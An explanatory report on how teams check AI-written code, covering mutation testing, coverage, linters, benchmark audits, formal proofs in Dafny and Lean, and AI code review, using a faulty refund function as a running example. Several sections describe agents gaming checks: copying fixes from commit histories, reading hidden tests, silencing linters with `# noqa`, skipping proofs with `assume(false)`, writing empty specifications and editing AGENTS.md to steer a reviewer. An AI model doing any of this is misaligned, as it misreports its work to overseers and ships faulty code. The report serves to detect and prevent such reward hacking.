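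Mutation testing measures how well tests detect faults in the code. A tool makes small changes to the program, such as altering a constant, negating a condition or removing a call, and runs the tests on each altered copy, called a mutant. If no test fails, the tests may be missing a check. In the refund function, changing `>` to `>=` makes the test for a refund of 100 fail, as it should. But the function might still pass every test if the line that sends the money were deleted, because the random test checks only the function's return value and the original three tests may do the same.

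The tool can't reveal the missing running total because there is no line for it to alter. Once the function is correct, the tool could delete the line that updates the total, and the three original tests would still pass. The team would then learn that it had never tested a second refund, ideally before an agent's later edit removed the same line.

The shop could also keep a scenario hidden from the agent, such as one where a customer returns a scarf on Monday and a coat on Tuesday, then claims for the coat again. The scenario becomes less useful if the team keeps sending failures back to the agent to fix, because the agent learns something about the scenario from each one. McCarthy writes that specifications and scenarios "drive agents" until the code converges, so StrongDM's scenarios are probably partly targets too.

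### How well coverage tracks the bugs that tests find

To tell whether its tests are improving, a team would ideally measure how many real bugs they catch, but nobody has a full list of the bugs in a program. Engineers therefore use proxies for test quality, too. The most common are coverage and the mutation score, which is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) drew 31,000 random subsets, of 3 to 3,000 tests each, from the existing test suites of five large open-source Java programs. They measured each subset's coverage and the share of mutants it caught. Because the subsets were random rather than chosen to raise coverage, the experiment shows how well coverage tracks a suite's ability to catch faults before anyone optimizes for coverage.

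In general, subsets with higher coverage caught more mutants, but they also contained more tests. Among subsets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and mutants caught was mostly low to moderate. For Joda Time, a date library, it fell from at least 0.80 to essentially zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, the correlation with the share of all mutants caught fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter kinds of coverage, which count branches or combinations of conditions instead of lines, gave nearly the same results. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage can point to undertested code, but a fixed level of coverage is a poor target.

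Holmes later disputed this way of controlling for size in a paper with Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). They show that comparing suites of equal size can hide a strong relationship between test adequacy and fault detection. In one example, 23 out of 6,068 tests detect a bug, and a random tenth of the tests includes at least one of those 23 about 91% of the time. Because most suites of that size find the bug, detection varies little between them, and the highest correlation any measure could reach is about 0.56.

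They instead built up suites one test at a time for 231 real bugs. Some suites accepted only tests that raised coverage, some accepted only tests that caught new mutants, and others added tests at random. Suites built using coverage or mutants beat random suites of the same size. Coverage did at least as well as mutants until no test could raise it further. After that, only mutants helped in choosing the next test. Using coverage first and then mutants worked best, which resembles what Google does.

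Coverage therefore seems to be a decent guide for choosing among tests developers have already written. It is weaker as a target, because an agent can meet it with tests that check nothing. Such tests raise a mutation score much less, since they catch only the mutants that crash or hang. Mutants also seem to be a fair substitute for real bugs. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) compared the two using 357 real bugs in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* According to Chen and colleagues, they found a moderate to strong correlation between catching mutants and catching real bugs, even after controlling for coverage.

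But a mutation score can become a target too. An agent could raise it by writing tests that expect whatever the current code does. For the faulty refund function, one such test would expect the second refund of 60 to succeed. The mutation score would be high, but that test would fail as soon as somebody fixed the bug.

### What linters catch

Linters with general-purpose rules find few of the bugs that developers later have to fix. For *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (2018), Habib and Pradel ran three widely used static bug detectors (linters that look for likely bugs) on 594 known bugs from 15 Java projects. The detectors missed 95.5% of the bugs. Results on artificial bugs tend to look better. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code* (2022) explains that such bugs are usually small changes to a single instruction and relatively easy to spot.

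Mehrpour and LaToza give a more hopeful estimate. They took problems that people had found in code reviews and restated them as rules, much as OpenAI's team does when it turns review comments into linter rules. They concluded that static analysis might be able to detect as many as three quarters of all bugs, according to *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (2023), a summary on the software research site It Will Never Work in Theory.

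The figures are so far apart because they measure different things. Habib and Pradel counted what existing tools found, while Mehrpour and LaToza estimated what tools could find if somebody wrote the right rules. Once an engineer has seen the double refund, it's easy to write a rule that rejects any function that sends money without recording it. Neither figure measures how many of next month's bugs last month's rules will catch, which is what a team would like to know. The rules should work best on mistakes that agents make repeatedly. There may be many of these, since Lopopolo reports that Codex copies patterns already in the codebase, including bad ones.

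An agent can also satisfy a linter by switching it off. In Python, for example, the comment `# noqa` makes several popular linters ignore a line. There seems to be little public data on how often coding agents do this, but a team can easily count such comments in its own code, and it can reject any change that adds one without an engineer's approval. Checks like this are simple to add, and they work best against shortcuts that engineers already know about.

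### Tests that reject correct code

The benchmarks used to compare coding models are a useful example of repairing checks, because researchers examine them far more closely than most companies examine their own tests. One early repair supported the view that better tests can close the gap. In 2023, the EvalPlus project took the 164 short problems that OpenAI had used to test its first Codex model and added automatically generated tests, increasing the total number about 80-fold. Many programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones, which showed that the original tests had been too thin.

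SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from an open-source Python project and runs hidden tests on its fix. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, estimated that only 5% to 10% of the 500 were still flawed.

The estimate was too low. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. It found material flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems were flawed.

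Most of these flaws made the tests reject correct code. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the task didn't mention. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that used a different name failed before any tests ran. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those in the task description. One bug report described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.

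A test that is too strict can be as misleading as one that is too lax. If a test rejects correct code for not using a name the task never states, a pass suggests that the model has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an unstated parameter, `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three could reproduce some original fixes or task details from memory.

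OpenAI has a stake in this judgment because, as the news site The Decoder points out, a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better than they are. OpenAI also audited problems that o3 often failed, so it was likely to find tests that reject correct code and unlikely to find tests that accept wrong code.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. By then, the pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI reviewed twice. In one review, agents that could run the code assessed the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. In the other, a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken.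 A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reports an independent audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

OpenAI argues that flaws like these have recently become easier to find, because models can now inspect tests, fixes and failed attempts in depth. This supports the claim that checks can improve quickly. But the agents and the engineers disagreed most about tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers called this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent-led review did so in only 4.1%. If that pattern holds elsewhere, agents are weakest at finding the flaws that matter most to a team merging their code.

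### Passes that the agent did not earn

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro for another reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record every past change. On some tasks built from real bugs, the files the agent received still contained the original fix.

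*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 passing attempts from five benchmarks. The researchers call a pass unearned if the work doesn't show the ability the task was meant to test. Some unearned passes are wrong or incomplete work that a weak test accepted. They count an unearned pass as a violation, roughly what this report calls reward hacking, only if the record shows a specific trick, a deliberate choice to use it and a connection to the grade. Language models made these judgements. Two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts by hand and agreed on 31. The models gave the same label on all 31, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

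The table gives the share of passed SWE-bench Pro tasks on which at least one passing attempt was a violation:

| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The figures describe particular test runs more than the models in general. Access to the commit history and the internet varied between runs, so Luo and colleagues don't credit the recent drop to better behaviour. In most of the violations, the agent read the answer in the commit history. A shop that needs a new refund function has no finished answer for the agent to find, so these rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would cheat there. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the reported rates ranged from 0% to about 13%.

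The same researchers repaired three tasks. In one, an agent had copied the official fix from the commit history. The researchers removed the fix from the environment, since editing the instructions or the grading script would not have helped, and agents then solved the task honestly. In another, three models had downloaded a finished description of a robot that they were supposed to reconstruct. After the researchers cut off internet access, only Fable 5 solved the task, in one of its three attempts.

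The remaining repair was incomplete. The researchers had blocked the route to the protected commit and confirmed that the old trick no longer worked. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and one of seven new attempts read it. Only new attempts could expose the copy, because replaying the old trick tested only the blocked route. After the researchers removed the copy, none of the next attempts reached the protected material.

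Other researchers have automated this cycle of attack and repair. In work that Luo and colleagues summarise, one agent looks for ways to cheat, another changes the tests to block them, and a third confirms that honest solutions still pass. The system found that 16% of 1,968 tasks could be cheated using the task description alone. On KernelBench, a benchmark for fast graphics-chip code, the repairs cut the attacker's success rate from 62% to zero, though a stronger attacker might find tricks that this one missed.

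## The case for stating invariants formally and proving them

However many test cases a team adds, an agent can still write code that fails on an input nobody tried. Advocates of formal methods would instead have an engineer state the required property in a formal language and have the agent write both the code and a proof that the code has that property for every input. A machine then checks the proof.

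### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

A specification is a formal statement of what a program must do. It usually pairs a precondition, which must be true when a function starts, with a postcondition, which must be true when it finishes. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that sorts every third item in a list. Its postcondition requires the output to contain the same items as the input, with every third item in sorted order and the rest left where they were, but it allows any sorting algorithm.

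Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a similar tool for Rust. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how such tools work. The verifier turns the code and the specification into proof obligations, which are logical statements such as "this index never runs past the end of the array", and passes them to an automatic solver. It then either certifies that every run satisfies the specification or lists the obligations it couldn't prove. The solver often needs hints from the code's author, such as a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop.

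In Lean, a language for both programs and mathematics, the user builds a proof, often with automated help, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Lean has several independent kernels. Lean (2026), a presentation by the project, points out that a disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

Retrying can get a wrong patch past a test suite, but a sound proof checker never accepts code that violates its specification, no matter how many attempts came before. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, says, "A proof cannot be gamed." That is true of the proof, but an agent or an engineer can still get the specification wrong.

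### Two specifications for the refund function

Suppose that `order.refunds` lists every amount the shop has sent back on an order, and that `Sum` adds up a list. In Dafny, the shop could specify the refund function like this:

```dafny
method Refund(order: Order, amount: int) returns (ok: bool)
  modifies order
  requires amount > 0
  requires Sum(order.refunds) <= order.paid
  ensures Sum(order.refunds) <= order.paid
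  ensures ok <==> Sum(old(order.refunds)) + amount <= order.paid
  ensures order.refunds == old(order.refunds) + (if ok then [amount] else [])
```

The `requires` lines are preconditions, the `ensures` lines are postconditions, and `old` means the value before the call. If total refunds did not exceed the payment before the call, they must not exceed it afterwards. The invariant holds for a new order, which has no refunds, and every call preserves it, so it holds after any number of calls. The last two lines rule out a function that refuses every refund or keeps a false record. The shop must also declare `order.paid` a constant, because otherwise an agent could satisfy the invariant by increasing the recorded payment.

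The faulty function fails this specification, because it ignores earlier refunds and Dafny therefore cannot prove that the total stays within the payment. But suppose that someone had written this instead:

```dafny
method Refund(order: Order, amount: int) returns (ok: bool)
  modifies order
  requires amount > 0
  ensures ok <==> amount <= order.paid
```

The faulty function satisfies this version, and the proof is valid for every positive amount, not just three. But the specification still allows the double refund because, like the tests, it treats each request as the first. Dafny can check that the code meets the specification, but not whether the specification matches what the shop wants. The specification has replaced the tests as the proxy.

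### Why advocates expect proofs to become routine

Until recently, the main objection to proofs was the labor they required. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) gives the example of seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. As of 2009, proving it correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Kleppmann expects AI to vastly reduce this labor and bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He thinks proofs suit language models well because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Engineers could then ignore AI-written code, as they now ignore the machine code that a compiler produces.

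*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) reports an early case in which Claude, with no special training in theorem proving, converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original for inputs smaller than a gibibyte. Claude chose that limit to make the proof easier. De Moura is Lean's chief architect, so he is not a neutral source, but anyone can recheck a Lean proof without trusting him.

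Both men accept that the difficulty moves to the specification. Kleppmann says that writing one is "vastly easier and quicker" than writing the proof by hand, and de Moura says it is easier than writing an optimised implementation. As a shortcut, de Moura suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct and having the AI prove that its fast version does the same thing. People could then review the specification instead of the code.

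How much reading this saves depends on the software. The zlib theorem covers a whole compression library in a few lines, but the full refund specification takes seven lines and the faulty function only five. In existing codebases, the specification can be much longer than the code being changed. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The fixes change 14 lines on average, but the median specification is 117 lines long, according to Ma, Zhang and colleagues. Much of the specification probably describes code around the fix, but someone still has to read it, in a language few engineers know.

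### Proving code against a given specification

Models have become good at writing small programs that meet a specification somebody else wrote. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested nine models on thousands of such tasks, mostly with five attempts each. In Dafny, 82% of the tasks were solved by at least one model, compared with 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model in each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%, respectively. On tasks from Verina, an earlier set of Lean problems, the share solved by at least one model was 87% in Dafny, 47% in Verus and 25% in Lean.

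Training against a verifier has since raised success rates on Dafny. Ma, Zhang and colleagues rewarded models for the share of proof obligations they met, so a nearly finished proof scored better than a program that didn't compile. Success on unseen Dafny programs rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. On unseen SWE-Proof tasks it rose from 56.3% to 100%, but those proofs concern a formal model of the fix. When the agent also had to write the patch for the real project, its patches passed the project's withheld tests on 72.5% of the issues.

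Larger programs remain difficult. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, gave agents 43 multi-module repositories with specifications written in Lean, and asked for all the code and all the proofs. The best agent finished 27. Agents often failed on properties that involve several modules, because they tried to prove each specification separately instead of building shared lemmas.

### Writing a specification that means what the engineer meant

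Measuring whether a model's specification is faithful is harder, and results vary widely with the method. Yang and colleagues asked six models to specify the 164 short problems that OpenAI had used to test its first Codex model. To pass, a specification had to accept an average of 756 correct results per problem, with a machine-checked proof for each, and none of ten wrong results could have such a proof. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28% of the problems, but the proofs caused much of the failure. When the same model wrote the proofs for specifications written by experts, even those specifications passed the test on correct results for only 30% of the problems.

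*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports a very different figure on nearly the same problems. It examines CLEVER, a benchmark in which a model must prove its specification equivalent to one written by a person, then write code and prove it correct. In the original evaluation, models completed 1 of the 161 problems. Newer agents wrote valid specifications for up to 98.8% of the problems and completed up to 96.2% of those whose fixed parts had no defects. The agents judged which specifications were valid, though the researchers inspected the best agent's work.

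The same audit found that 80 of CLEVER's 161 human-written specifications were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. Fifteen used "P and Q" in place of "if P, then Q". On 34 of the flawed problems, Claude Opus 4.6 still wrote code and proved that it met the flawed specification. The exercises were short and well known, and specialists had written the specifications, so the shop's engineers should not expect to get theirs right just by reading them carefully.

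On real projects, Claude Opus 4.8 did worse. Ma, Mikek and colleagues found counterexamples to about a quarter of its patches that had passed every hidden test. Giving it a correct specification raised the share of issues it resolved from 85% to 95%. Asking it to write its own specification brought no improvement, and only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit by AI reviewers that tried to refute them. Most of those that failed constrained only part of the required behaviour, as the weak refund specification does. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) also identifies specification quality as a bottleneck, based on 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python.

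The specification should also be written before the code, preferably by someone who hasn't seen any of it. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models wrote specifications for code that was wrong. Few of these specifications would have accepted the faulty code, but those that did usually did so because the model had followed the code instead of the requirement (82% of such cases for GPT-5.5). An agent that specifies the refund function after writing it could easily produce the weak version.

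### Empty specifications and skipped proofs

A verifier can also accept code that has almost nothing to prove. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced another team's method for writing Python programs through Dafny, using Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs on one benchmark, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had checked basic properties of these programs, such as termination, but not whether they computed the right answer. Claude had probably copied the example in its prompt, which had no postcondition either.

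Vempaty and colleagues' system requires at least one postcondition in each verified component to refer to a definition in a separately written specification. On two Rust benchmarks, 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, although errors in translation or in the tests could explain some of the failures.

Training can encourage empty specifications. *SpecRL* (2026) warns that a meaningless specification that verifies can earn a higher reward than a meaningful one that doesn't, and therefore gives no reward for statements such as `ensures true`. That filter would not stop the weak refund specification, which does constrain the code. A better way to find such weaknesses is to check the specification against wrong code or outputs. Post2Exe turns a postcondition into a runnable program and gives it incorrect outputs. SWE-Proof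 checks that the original buggy code fails to verify and that slightly altered versions of the fix fail too. If the shop did the same with its faulty function, the weak specification would accept it, which would expose the problem. But someone has to supply the wrong code, so the team is choosing cases again.

Agents can also skip the proof by misusing assumptions. Verifiers let programmers declare some facts without proving them, because programs depend on hardware and libraries outside the verified code. *TLA-Verus* (2026) describes how an agent can write `assume(false)`. Anything follows from a false statement, so Verus reports no errors. Ma, Zhang and colleagues look for such declarations and check that the specification has not changed. In their scoring, a complete honest proof gets 2 to 3 points and a partial honest proof gets 0 to 1. Changing the specification gets at most 0, and assuming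 the conclusion gets at most −2. Ye and colleagues copy the agent's work into a clean project and reject any proof that relies on an unapproved assumption.

Skipped proofs are a much smaller problem than weak specifications, because a program can usually find an unproved assumption, while the weak refund specification looks ordinary.

### What a specification leaves out

A proof about the refund function has to assume something about the payment provider. The specification assumes that each entry in `order.refunds` is one payment. If the provider pays, fails to confirm and then pays again when the shop retries, the list shows a refund of 60 but the customer has received 120. SWE-Proof also makes assumptions about how existing code and libraries behave. It tests these against the real functions with random inputs, which can find mistakes but can't prove there are none. Its proofs are about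 a separate formal version of each fix, so it relies on tests and AI auditors to check that this version matches the project's Python.

The Dafny specification also describes only one call at a time, so it doesn't cover two requests that arrive at once. De Moura points to Veil, a tool built on Lean that can prove properties of distributed systems, but the shop would have to describe how its requests overlap before any tool could help.

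Performance under load is harder still. An engineer can prove a limit on the number of steps a function takes, but the time a customer waits also depends on the hardware, the database and other users' requests. Leaving speed out of the specification is also risky, because an agent could then meet it with a much slower algorithm. In Vero, agents sometimes avoided a difficult proof by replacing the original algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications.

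A postcondition can only describe what a program does when it runs, so it can't express readability. An agent could prove the refund invariant for a clear ten-line function or for a tangled 200-line one that no one at the shop would dare to change.

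## The case that an AI reviewer can judge what tests leave out

A language model can read that tangled 200-line function and object to it, even though no test or proof rules it out. Advocates of AI review think a model can also judge much else that tests and specifications omit. A model that reads the request, the change and the surrounding code can compare the code with what the engineer meant, which no finite set of tests fully states. For example, the three refund tests leave open whether the limit applies to each refund or to the total. If the engineer asked for a function that lets customers return items one at a time but never get back more than they paid, the limit must apply to the total. A reviewer that has read the request can see that the code limits each refund instead.

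The other argument for AI review is that human reviewers can't keep up. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the company's median wait for a first review was often hours. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), the software engineer Osmani cites data on 22,000 developers, in which merges without any review rose by 31.3% as teams adopted more AI. Osmani notes that the data come from Faros AI, which sells to this market.

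### What the reviewer reads and runs

The simplest AI reviewer receives only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. It is fast, but it can't see that the shop's payments module already has a function for recording refunds. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that OpenAI's reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole repository and could run code. Training it specifically for code review improved it further. Running code lets a reviewer check a suspected bug, for example by requesting the second refund of 60.

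GitHub's Copilot code review also explores the repository and reads linked issues, which are the bug reports and feature requests behind a pull request. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* claims that this helps it flag code that looks reasonable in isolation but doesn't match the project's requirements. A team can also connect it to documentation, issue trackers and incident records. But according to GitHub, it skips some files, including package.json, which lists the outside libraries a JavaScript project uses, so it won't review the line where an agent adds a new library.

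Copilot also reads the team's written instructions from the branch under review, not from the main codebase, so a team can try new instructions before merging them. But a coding agent could presumably edit AGENTS.md in the same pull request as the refund function, and the reviewer would then follow the edited version.

GitHub's Rubber Duck reviews a coding agent's work before the agent opens a pull request. It checks the agent's plan, any complex code, and the tests before they run. It uses a model from a different company than the agent's, because a model that reviews its own work may repeat its mistakes. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026) describes some of the faults it caught. In one, a loop overwrote the same entry each time, so three of four search categories disappeared without an error message. In another, new code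 had stopped writing a value that three other files still read, which would have broken a website's email confirmations. A test would have caught either fault only if somebody had thought to write it. GitHub chose these examples, though, so they don't show how often the reviewer succeeds.

### From a suspicion to a published comment

A model asked to find problems produces many suspicions, and some are wrong. GitHub now runs several reviewers on each change and filters what they find. The table gives GitHub's own figures, as reported in Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026):

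| Level | Reviewers | Filter | Estimated share of issues caught | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4 | Vote | 57% | $0.19 | About 4 minutes |
| Balanced | 3 | Another AI reviewer checks the findings | 61% | $1.18 | About 4 minutes |
| Max | 8, on three models | Another AI reviewer checks and combines the findings | 67% | $7.90 | 12 minutes |

Balanced has been the default setting since October 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026). Max costs about 40 times as much as Lite and still misses a third of the issues. The comparison is rough because GitHub tested Max only on internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft, while its tests of Lite and Balanced included outside projects.

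Voting removes false alarms but also discards reports of subtle bugs. Suppose Copilot publishes a comment when at least two of four reviewers agree (GitHub's actual threshold may differ), and the reviewers make mistakes independently. A false alarm that each reviewer has a 10% chance of raising is published about 5% of the time. A bug that each reviewer spots half the time is reported 69% of the time. But a bug that each spots only 20% of the time is reported 18% of the time, even though there is a 59% chance that at least one reviewer noticed it.

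A reviewer that checks other reviewers' findings can keep one that only a single reviewer made, because it looks at the evidence instead of counting votes. In GitHub's example, a reviewer warned that an app would crash when a product was missing. The checker opened a file outside the change, saw that the app already handled missing products, and had grounds to drop the warning.

### Why developers prefer silence to false alarms

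Precision is the share of a reviewer's comments that are right, and recall is the share of the real problems that it reports. OpenAI faced a trade-off between them with CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that wrote critiques of ChatGPT's code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports that contractors inserted bugs into code and compared critiques of it. They rated whether each critique caught the inserted bug, whether it missed any severe problem, and whether it contained nitpicks or invented bugs. A long critique that makes many points usually catches more real problems, but it is also more likely to include invented ones.

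OpenAI reported that the contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 63% of the time on bugs that nobody had planted, partly because CriticGPT nitpicked less and invented fewer problems. OpenAI could also adjust how aggressively CriticGPT looked for problems. Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT's design suited simpler tasks and wasn't fit for deployment.

Their newer reviewer deliberately gives up some recall for precision. They value a comment by this formula:

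P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a real bug saves an hour, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5. A comment with an 80% chance of being right saves 37 minutes on average, while one with a 20% chance loses 2 minutes. The break-even point is about 23%. If the bug is a double refund that would take ten hours to sort out, the break-even point falls to about 2.5%, so a reviewer of payment code should report much weaker suspicions. OpenAI lets teams adjust this balance through their AGENTS.md files.

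The formula treats each comment separately, but false alarms also make engineers less likely to check the next comment. This is alarm fatigue. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 pull requests contain 40 bugs, at most one in each:

| | Cautious reviewer | Thorough reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 25 | 120 |
| Correct comments | 20 | 32 |
| Precision | 80% | 27% |
| Recall | 50% | 80% |
| Share of comments that engineers check | 90% | 40% |
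| Bugs fixed | 18 | 13 |

The thorough reviewer finds 12 more bugs than the cautious one, but the team fixes 5 fewer. The thorough reviewer would lead to more fixes only if engineers checked more than 56% of its comments. This argument for precision is weaker when a coding agent checks the comments, because the agent doesn't get bored. But an agent that acts on a false alarm may break working code.

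The cautious reviewer misses bugs in the pull requests it doesn't comment on. If its five false alarms all fall on sound changes, it leaves 75 pull requests without comment, and 20 of those contain a bug. A pull request with no comment therefore has a 27% chance of containing a bug, down from 40% before the review, which is useful but hardly a guarantee. When GitHub published its account of Copilot's first 60 million reviews, Copilot was making no comment in 29% of its reviews. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk" because teams may start to treat a clean review as proof of safety.

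Osmani describes an experiment in which an engineer ran four commercial AI reviewers on 146 pull requests. Together they flagged 617 different places in the code, and 93.4% of those places were flagged by only one of the four tools. Either each tool missed most of the problems that the others found, or many of the comments were false alarms. The overlap alone doesn't show which, but neither explanation supports relying on one tool.

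When OpenAI uses automated checks to train coding models, it tries to catch as many mistakes as possible and accepts more false alarms than it would from a deployed reviewer, since no engineer has to read them. These checks can also use extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to infer what the developer wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one verifier for both training and deployment. A model trained to satisfy an over-sensitive verifier may become too cautious, or write in a style that frustrates the people who use it.

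### How developers measure a good review

As of October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive, though this counts only people who chose to react. Within OpenAI, where the reviewer checks every pull request, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

Trębacz and colleagues also found that review comments led to a change 53% of the time on pull requests written by people, compared with 46% on those written entirely by Codex. They take this to mean that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. However, the reviewer and the coding agent use the same underlying model, so they may share some blind spots.

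A code change made in response to a review comment is better evidence that the comment was useful than a thumbs-up, because it takes more effort, but it is still a proxy. An engineer may leave a correct comment alone because the problem is minor, and a coding agent told to address every comment will make changes even when the comment is wrong. If teams increasingly hand review comments to agents, the share of comments that lead to changes could rise without the comments getting any better.

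The definitions also vary so much that comparisons between companies are nearly meaningless. GitHub estimates that 75% of the comments from its Balanced level point to real issues. Osmani cites a benchmark in which CodeRabbit, a widely used reviewer, had a precision of about 49%. Osmani also cites a report from Anthropic that its engineers marked under 1% of findings as incorrect. An engineer who ignores a wrong comment doesn't mark it as incorrect, so the Anthropic figure probably makes its reviewer look better than the others.

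Recall is harder to measure because it requires a list of the real problems. GitHub's benchmark, ReviewBench, uses 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026), GitHub gathered known problems from human reviewers, later changes to the code, analysis tools and AI models. The benchmark counts how many each AI reviewer finds, and an AI judge decides whether any additional findings are valid. With a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, while the best single-model setup caught 61.3%. Neither figure can account for bugs that every person and tool missed.

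GitHub estimates recall on live pull requests from how much human review is still needed. By that measure, recall rose 13.6% when GitHub combined several runs of a model into one Lite review. But the estimate would also rise if people stopped looking for problems, even if the AI reviewer found no more of them.

OpenHands, a company that makes coding agents, has a similar difficulty. Its *The Verification Stack* (2026) defines precision as the share of its reviewer's suggestions that reach the merged code, and recall as the share of all adopted suggestions that came from the reviewer. A pull request with no suggestions counts as perfect precision, so a reviewer that never commented would get a perfect score on that measure. A reviewer's recall would also rise if its human colleagues made fewer suggestions.

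Engineers most want to know whether fewer bugs reach users. Trębacz and colleagues report, without giving a figure, that fewer merged pull requests now need a later bug fix. This is a closer measure of that than any count of comments.

### Advice and approval

Copilot now assesses in every review whether the pull request is ready to approve, but this is only advice unless a team has switched on Copilot's approvals. GitHub explains that administrators can limit those approvals to certain file paths. The shop could let Copilot approve edits to its help pages but require a person to approve changes to the payments module and AGENTS.md.

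When an engineer asks Copilot to write a pull request, GitHub doesn't count that engineer's approval, so someone else has to approve it. Copilot may give that approval if the team has turned on Copilot approvals. GitHub's documentation still advises teams to supplement Copilot's reviews with a human review.

Trębacz and colleagues defend AI review by arguing that checking code can take less work than writing it. Writing a correct change often requires a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong may take only one well-chosen test. They studied this by varying how much computation the reviewer could use on code with problems that people had already confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the severe problems even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code.

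This is compatible with the Qwen Team's claim that checking has become harder than writing, because the two are about different tasks. A reviewer can show that the function is wrong by finding one double refund, but to approve it, the reviewer has to rule out double refunds, negative amounts, simultaneous requests and every other possible fault. The experiment measured how well the reviewer found known faults, so it is stronger evidence for using AI reviewers to comment on code than for using them to approve it.

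### Who should check what

Most advocates of AI review want to keep the other checks. They propose that tests check behaviour, linters enforce rules, an AI reviewer compares the change with its purpose, and people examine the changes that could do serious harm. Osmani would give a configuration change a linter and a quick look. A change to payments would get type checks, tests, two different AI reviewers, a security review and a person who owns that system. He keeps tests and linters strict because a confident explanation can't change their results, though it might change an AI reviewer's.

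Osmani advises engineers to treat an AI review as "a sensor, not a verdict". On his own open-source projects, he has Claude Code or Codex sort pull requests by risk. He spends a few minutes confirming the ones that look safe and reads the dangerous ones carefully. He makes every merge decision himself. He accepts that a developer working alone, with no users, could reasonably let AI review almost everything.

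He also thinks models rarely flag a requirement nobody wrote down. A reviewer could probably infer that refunds shouldn't exceed the payment, because nearly every shop wants that. It would be much less likely to infer that a particular shop refunds gifts to the person who bought them.

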